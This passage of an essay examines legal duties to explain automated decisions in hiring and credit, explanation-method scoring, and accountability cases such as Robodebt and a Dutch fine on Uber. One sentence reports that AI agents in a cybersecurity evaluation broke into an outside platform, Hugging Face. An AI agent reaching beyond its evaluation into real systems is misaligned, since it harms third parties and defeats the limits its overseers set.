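Article 86 lets the rejected candidate demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules, it covers a decision that a recruiter made with the system's help. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the candidate considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

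The employer has to explain the decision, which is not quite the same as explaining the model. The employer could say that the system ranked the candidate 40th of 200, that a recruiter read only the first 30 applications, and that relevant experience counted most in the ranking. The candidate would then know that no human read the application, which might be the most useful fact for a complaint. This explanation would not reveal whether the ranking used a wrong graduation date.

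The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that credit scoring will count as high-risk from that month. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it is arguable whether the right it grants already applies. A candidate could say that it does, because Annex III already lists hiring systems. An employer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter.

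### Explaining a refusal of consumer credit

People who apply for consumer credit in the EU have a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive. If the creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing of personal data, they are entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), the new rules have applied to banks since 20 November 2026 and also cover "buy now, pay later" offers.

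The word "involved" makes this right much easier to use than the GDPR's, because a refused applicant has to prove only that automated processing played a part, not that a score was decisive. The applicant can also use the explanation to point out a mistake when asking the bank for a review.

However, the bank owes the explanation even if another organisation did the important calculation. A bank that buys a score from SCHUFA may not know how SCHUFA weighs its data. Górski warns that when several organisations share responsibility for a system, each may understand only its own part. The bank could explain that it refuses everyone below 90 per cent, but the applicant would still have to ask SCHUFA why the score was 85.

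Article 86 of the AI Act applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski thinks this excludes credit scoring entirely. But the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages, for example, so someone refused a mortgage may still need Article 86.

### The American duty to give reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. A lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a loan officer or an automated system makes the decision.

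A lender's stated reason can be as short as "length of employment". The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A reason this short is enough to alert somebody who has been in the same job for ten years to a possible error. It is less useful for recourse because it doesn't tell applicants how much longer they would need to be employed.

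The commentary accepts several ways of picking the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed, and this choice can change which reasons the lender gives. Suppose the invented bank's reference applicant is the average of all applicants, and that those who only just pass average an income of €45,000, a debt of €9,000 and 0.6 years in the job.

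| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Years in the job | −1.0 | +0.2 |

On the first comparison, the applicant's main problem is her short time in the job. On the second, her time in the job counts in her favour and her main problem is debt. Both lists of reasons are true, and the lender decides which one she sees.

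In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in guidance that lenders must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms. The Bureau can withdraw the guidance, but the duty would remain because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to determine numerically which explanation method a company should use to comply with the AI Act. They chose ten methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, and rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. They used ChatGPT to generate the first ratings, then changed every one after checking the literature. A legal expert among them decided which properties each article of the Act requires.

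Each method's score for an article is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity (where simpler explanations score higher). Within each category, a required property has a weight of 1 and a partly required one 0.5. SHAP scored highest for every article. The table shows four methods' scores for Article 86. The figures for LIME and for DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, come from applying the formula to the published ratings.

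| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Averaging scores is a doubtful way to measure compliance, because it lets a method offset failure on one requirement with a good score on another. The researchers treat stability as mandatory under Article 86. Anchors got the lowest possible stability rating and still came second thanks to its short rules, although a court would be unlikely to excuse an unreliable explanation for being brief.

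The ratings also describe the methods rather than the people who read the explanations, so the score doesn't measure whether a rejected candidate understood the explanation or could use it to complain. SHAP got full marks for faithfulness, but even exact SHAP values can mislead a reader about what would happen if an input changed. The researchers found that the methods' ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary their own ratings in the same way, although the ratings are less certain than the weights.

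Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance and that the ratings only compare these ten methods with one another. The ratings are still useful for ruling methods out. A company planning to use LIME to answer candidates should take the method's low ratings for faithfulness and stability seriously.

### Whether the law needs justifications instead

Górski believes this whole approach is wrong to start from technical explanations, which developers invented for their own purposes and which confuse customers. In studies by Górski and others, lawyers were unsure what to do with passages that an AI had highlighted as important. If companies can satisfy the law with such material, the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction".

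Górski's alternative draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge must state the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but is not asked for a record of the neurons that fired during the trial. A Polish judge cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit bureau's score either.

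Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already supports this reading, because it requires an account of the processing's "significance" and "effects" as well as its logic. Guidance endorsed by the European data protection authorities also supports it, because it recommends that companies state why they consider each category of data pertinent. No attribution method can provide that reason. SHAP can show that job tenure lowered a score by 1.0, but not why a bank should consider job tenure.

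This would allow a bank to give sound reasons that had nothing to do with its model's refusal, as would the right to justification that Babic and colleagues defend. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to prevent false statements. Such a system might produce very persuasive justifications, but nobody could tell which were true without the technical evidence.

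The courts' requirements are also a reason to keep technical explanations. A company can't describe the principles it "actually applied" without finding out what its model does, and SCHUFA can't explain how it weighs types of data without disclosing something about the weights. A debt adviser or a lawyer could read the details on the applicant's behalf and use them to check the bank's letter.

Despite its more radical title, Górski's paper proposes interpreting the right to an explanation broadly enough to include a justification as well. This is a better position than the one in the title. The bank's letter should justify the refusal, and the technical record should confirm that the decision was based on the reasons in the letter. If the letter cites the applicant's short time in her job but the record shows that her postcode decided the case, she has a much stronger complaint than either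 document alone would give her.

### The reason behind each duty

None of these duties has trust as its main purpose. The AI Act's preamble lists explainability among the things that make AI trustworthy, but no article requires that an explanation increase anyone's trust. The table gives the reason that best fits each duty's wording and the rulings on it.

| Duty | Who must explain, and to whom | Main reason |
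|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) with Article 22 | Whoever made the automated decision, to the person it affects | Correcting a decision; actionability if the explanation includes a counterfactual |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider, to the authorities | Correcting a model |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to the deployer | Calibrated belief |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, through a design that the people overseeing the system can understand | Calibrated belief |
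| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to the person affected | Correcting a decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender, to the consumer | Correcting a decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender, to the applicant | Correcting a decision; actionability to a limited extent |

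## Why an explanation does not by itself make anyone accountable

A bank could comply with all these duties and still not be accountable to anyone. A refused applicant might get a faithful, readable letter but have nobody to appeal to. Or an official might read the letter, agree that the refusal was indefensible, and have no power to reverse it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal and need not come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still publish a finding that leads parliament to put pressure on a minister. But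 consequences have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

Of the items on this list, an explanation of a model supplies only the account, and usually only part of that. Bovens requires an explanation of conduct, and the bank's conduct includes buying the model, setting its threshold and continuing to use it after people complained. A SHAP plot explains none of these decisions. Publishing more explanations would not make up for a missing forum either, because a bank can publish information without any particular body being responsible for examining it.

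To pass judgment, a forum also needs a standard and some evidence that does not come from the actor.

### A rule that anyone could follow

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients under a scheme called Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated it. Robodebt used no machine learning, and anyone could have done its main calculation on paper.

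According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's employment income for the whole year from tax records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they failed.

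Averaging a year's income across its fortnights works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit of $600, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to $100. The department therefore demands $500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $6,500, although she owes nothing.

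The Royal Commission found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It did not collect all of this. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and reached a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

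People who knew the rule could see what was wrong with it. In ANU Reporter, Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the data for the inquiry, recalled warning about averaging in 2017 and thinking "they can't possibly have done that". Those who received the demands often knew less, because the letters did not explain how a debt had arisen. Good explanations therefore did not reach everyone, but ignorance of the rule can't account for how long the scheme lasted. By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and the scheme continued until late 2019.

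Several bodies could have stopped the scheme. Cabinet could have refused to approve it in 2015, but the proposal did not disclose that averaging would be used or mention any legal obstacle to it, according to the inquiry's finding quoted in LSJ, a legal magazine. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might conflict with social security law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

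On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's remarks, cites the inquiry's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal had found against averaging. But the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The Canberra Times quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". The department also chose not to appeal, though an appeal would have brought the cases before a higher tier of the tribunal and made them public. The New Daily (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling, and told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

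The tribunal therefore had an explanation, a legal standard and the power to judge, but its judgments affected only the individual case. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful and the Federal Court ruled against it, both in late 2019.

Averaging takes one sentence to explain, but finding out who had known it was unlawful took far more work. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the inquiry heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, and the government produced more than 958,000 documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people and found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It referred neither to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case. Key admissions made during its own investigation were inadmissible, so the fuller account that investigators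 had obtained could not lead to a conviction.

The inquiry's recommendations cover each part of Bovens's definition:

| Condition | How it failed | What the Royal Commission recommended |
|---|---|---|
| An account | Letters did not explain how a debt had arisen | Tell people that a decision is automated and explain the process in plain language |
| A forum that can ask | An official misled the Ombudsman | Make agencies help the Ombudsman by law, and strengthen the Ombudsman's power to obtain information |
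| A judgment with effect | The department disregarded rulings that the public could not read | Publish significant rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention |
| Consequences | Former officials were largely out of reach | Allow disciplinary declarations against former staff and agency heads |

Better explanations would have addressed only the problem in the first row. The Australian Government has accepted 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. The inquiry's own list has a 57th, which would end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. In March 2026 Kate Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, was still calling for legislation to govern automated decisions in the public service.

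A simple explanation can lead to quick action if the other conditions hold. In 2020 students in England learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly according to their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Students protested, as Brookings describes, and ministers withdrew the grades within days. The students all received their results at once, and everybody knew which ministers were responsible. Robodebt letters, by contrast, reached people one at a time, which probably made it easier to treat each complaint as an isolated case.

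### Somebody who has to answer

Many laws try to make someone responsible by requiring a person to review an algorithm's output before a decision is made. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them, which fits the evidence on overreliance. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make governments feel safe adopting faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the caseworker who approved the output tends to be blamed, while the agency that chose the algorithm and the firm that sold it avoid responsibility.

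An explanation can make this worse. If the caseworker's screen showed reasons for every score, the agency can argue that the caseworker had everything needed to catch the mistake. But the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. A reviewer with 200 account suspensions to clear in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, including reading the explanation.

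In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making decisions about drivers with no human involved. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low between 2018 and 2022. The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that first received the complaint, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" and says that deactivations for suspected fraud were temporary, whereas those for low ratings could be permanent.

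Uber disputes this. According to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human review and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. But giving every driver a clear and accurate explanation of how the software worked would not have made the deactivations lawful, because Uber would still have broken the ban on fully automated decisions.

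PPC Land quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". If Green is right, such a review may achieve very little. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites European regulators' guidelines, under which a "token review" does not count as human involvement. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary. An inspector could check this by measuring how often reviewers disagree with the software and how long they spend on each case.

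Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This rightly makes the agency accountable, because it chooses the algorithm. But approval is a weak safeguard when it rests on poor information, as it did when Cabinet approved Robodebt.

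Even without an algorithm, outsiders often can't tell who in an organisation did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to assign responsibility despite it. A forum can hold responsible the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. The Dutch authority fined Uber as a company, so it didn't need to find out which employee had set the rating threshold. Australia's anti-corruption investigators judged each person separately, which is the fairest method but requires evidence of what each person knew.

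Some philosophers think machine learning makes the problem worse. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it creates a responsibility gap. The makers of a learning system cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for its actions, and nobody can sensibly blame the system itself. The usual reply is that somebody chose to deploy the system. A bank that can't predict its model's mistakes knows this when it starts using the model, so it can fairly be asked to justify the risk.

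I think this reply is right about accountability and less convincing about blame.

A bank that tested and monitored its model well may not deserve blame for a mistake nobody could have foreseen, but it can still owe the applicant an answer, a correction and compensation.

The reply also leaves open which of several choices matters most when one company builds a system, another adapts it and a third uses it. Knowing what the system did may not settle this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reconstructed much of the agents' behaviour within weeks. But liability remained in dispute, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

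### Records that another company holds

Suppose the invented bank replaces its own formula with a supplier's language model that reads loan files and recommends a decision. The bank owes its applicants an explanation, but the supplier runs the model and may itself rent it from a third company. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

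Companies that use an outside AI service often log what they send and what comes back. According to Piernot, these logs tend to omit the model version, the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the configuration, the thresholds, and any later processing of the model's answer. Suppliers also update and replace their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

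An applicant whom the bank refused in March might complain in October, after the supplier replaced the model in June. The bank can run her file through the new model and get a perfectly faithful explanation of the result, but it will explain the new model's decision rather than the one made in March. If the new model approves her, that doesn't prove the old one was wrong, and if it refuses her because of her debts, the old one may have refused her for some other reason.

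The bank could prevent this by buying only from suppliers that agree to keep old versions and their settings. A large bank has the bargaining power to insist on such terms, but a small employer that subscribes to hiring software probably doesn't. A legal duty on suppliers would therefore protect that employer's applicants better than a duty on the employer alone.

### Holding an organisation to account without explaining its model

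Good logs can establish what happened, but not that the decision was right. If the bank records the model version, the inputs, the output and the name of the employee who approved it, a reviewer can correct a wrong debt figure and run the same model again. The organisation that keeps the logs also decides what to record and may be able to alter them later, so they are better evidence if an outsider holds a copy. Similarly, on a small scale, the Royal Commission recommended that the Ombudsman keep its own log of communications with a department under investigation.

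Testing outcomes can show that a system is inaccurate or treats groups differently. An auditor could have picked 200 Robodebt demands at random, collected the payslips and counted how many of the debts were real, without knowing that the system averaged income. Or suppose a bank refuses 300 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap. With 20 applicants of each sex, the same rates would mean 6 refusals and 8, which could easily be chance, so a small lender's figures may be inconclusive for years. Even the larger bank's result does not show why women are refused more often, or which of the 400 should have received a loan.

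Outside audits can combine logs, outcome tests and inspection of the system. Brookings recommends independent auditing, together with updated liability rules, because users should not have to judge a system or force changes to it. An audit can establish that a system met a stated standard when the auditor examined it. The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt shows how much that finding depends on the auditor's sources. An auditor who relies on the organisation's own description may certify a system that differs from the one in use. The auditor also has to ask the right question, because an accurate system can still be unlawful.

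Cryptography can remove some of the need to take an organisation's word. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that disclosing a system's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and propose verifiable commitments instead. Before making any decisions, the bank would compute

c = Commit(R, r)

where R is its decision rule and r is a random number, and publish c. Nobody can work out the rule from c, and the bank cannot later find a different rule that fits the same c. It is like putting the rule in a sealed envelope and handing the envelope to the public. For each applicant, the bank would then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement proved. Here the statement is that the applicant's result came from applying the committed rule to the applicant's data.

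These proofs show that the bank fixed its rule in advance and applied the same one to everybody, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. A bank could not secretly use a harsher rule for one applicant, or swap in a fairer model when it recognised an auditor's test. Few other methods offer so strong a guarantee while keeping the rule secret. But the proofs don't show whether the rule was any good, so somebody with authority still has to inspect and judge it. The Australian government could have committed to income averaging in 2015 and proved that it had applied averaging to all its unlawful debts. The proof would be valid even if the tax data were wrong.

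Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm its system causes, whether or not anyone was careless. A claimant doesn't need to show how the model works or who made the mistake, so strict liability is the most direct answer to the responsibility gap. It also gives the organisation a reason to find faults that outsiders can't see. If a model's errors cost 20 people €5,000 each every year, full liability would cost the organisation €100,000 a year, so a €60,000 repair would be worthwhile. If only 2 of every 20 claim, the yearly cost falls to €10,000 and the repair takes six years to pay for itself.

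Strict liability suits physical injuries better than refusals. A patient who receives the wrong dose has plainly suffered harm, but an applicant who is refused a loan has a claim only if the bank should have lent to her, and strict liability does not settle whether it should have. The people responsible may also not be the ones who pay. Taxpayers, not the officials who designed Robodebt, funded the government's settlement with the scheme's victims.

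### When the law asks for reasons

None of these methods is enough when the lawfulness of a decision depends on the reason for it. An employer may lawfully reject more women than men in some circumstances, but may not reject them because they are women. Unequal outcomes are evidence of discrimination, but the employer can answer that a legitimate requirement caused them. To resolve the dispute, a court may need to know what the model relied on.

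It may also need to know what people intended. An explanation of the model can't supply this, since the intentions that matter are those of the people who built, bought or kept using it. The finding that an Australian official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman came from documents and witnesses, and no analysis of the averaging formula could have produced it. An explanation of a model can show what the people in charge would have discovered if they had looked. Together with a dated email reporting the problem, that could be strong evidence that they knew.

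Explanation also mattered in Robodebt because the tribunal could not have ruled averaging unlawful without knowing that the debts came from it. If an opaque model had produced the same debts, hundreds of successful appeals would have shown that the model was unreliable, but not that it calculated income unlawfully.

A forum can deal with a missing explanation by deciding who loses without it. If a department has to prove each debt, a demand it can't explain fails. Robodebt reversed this burden and required people to disprove debts going back as far as 2010, for which many would no longer have had payslips. Courts do not always put the burden on the user of the algorithm either. Brookings notes that in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a challenge to the use of a risk score in criminal sentencing, neither the lack of an explanation nor the possibility of racial bias violated due process. Had the burden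 fallen on the state, it would have had to justify the score or do without it. Putting the burden on a bank would likewise give it a strong reason to choose a model it can explain and a supplier that keeps its records.
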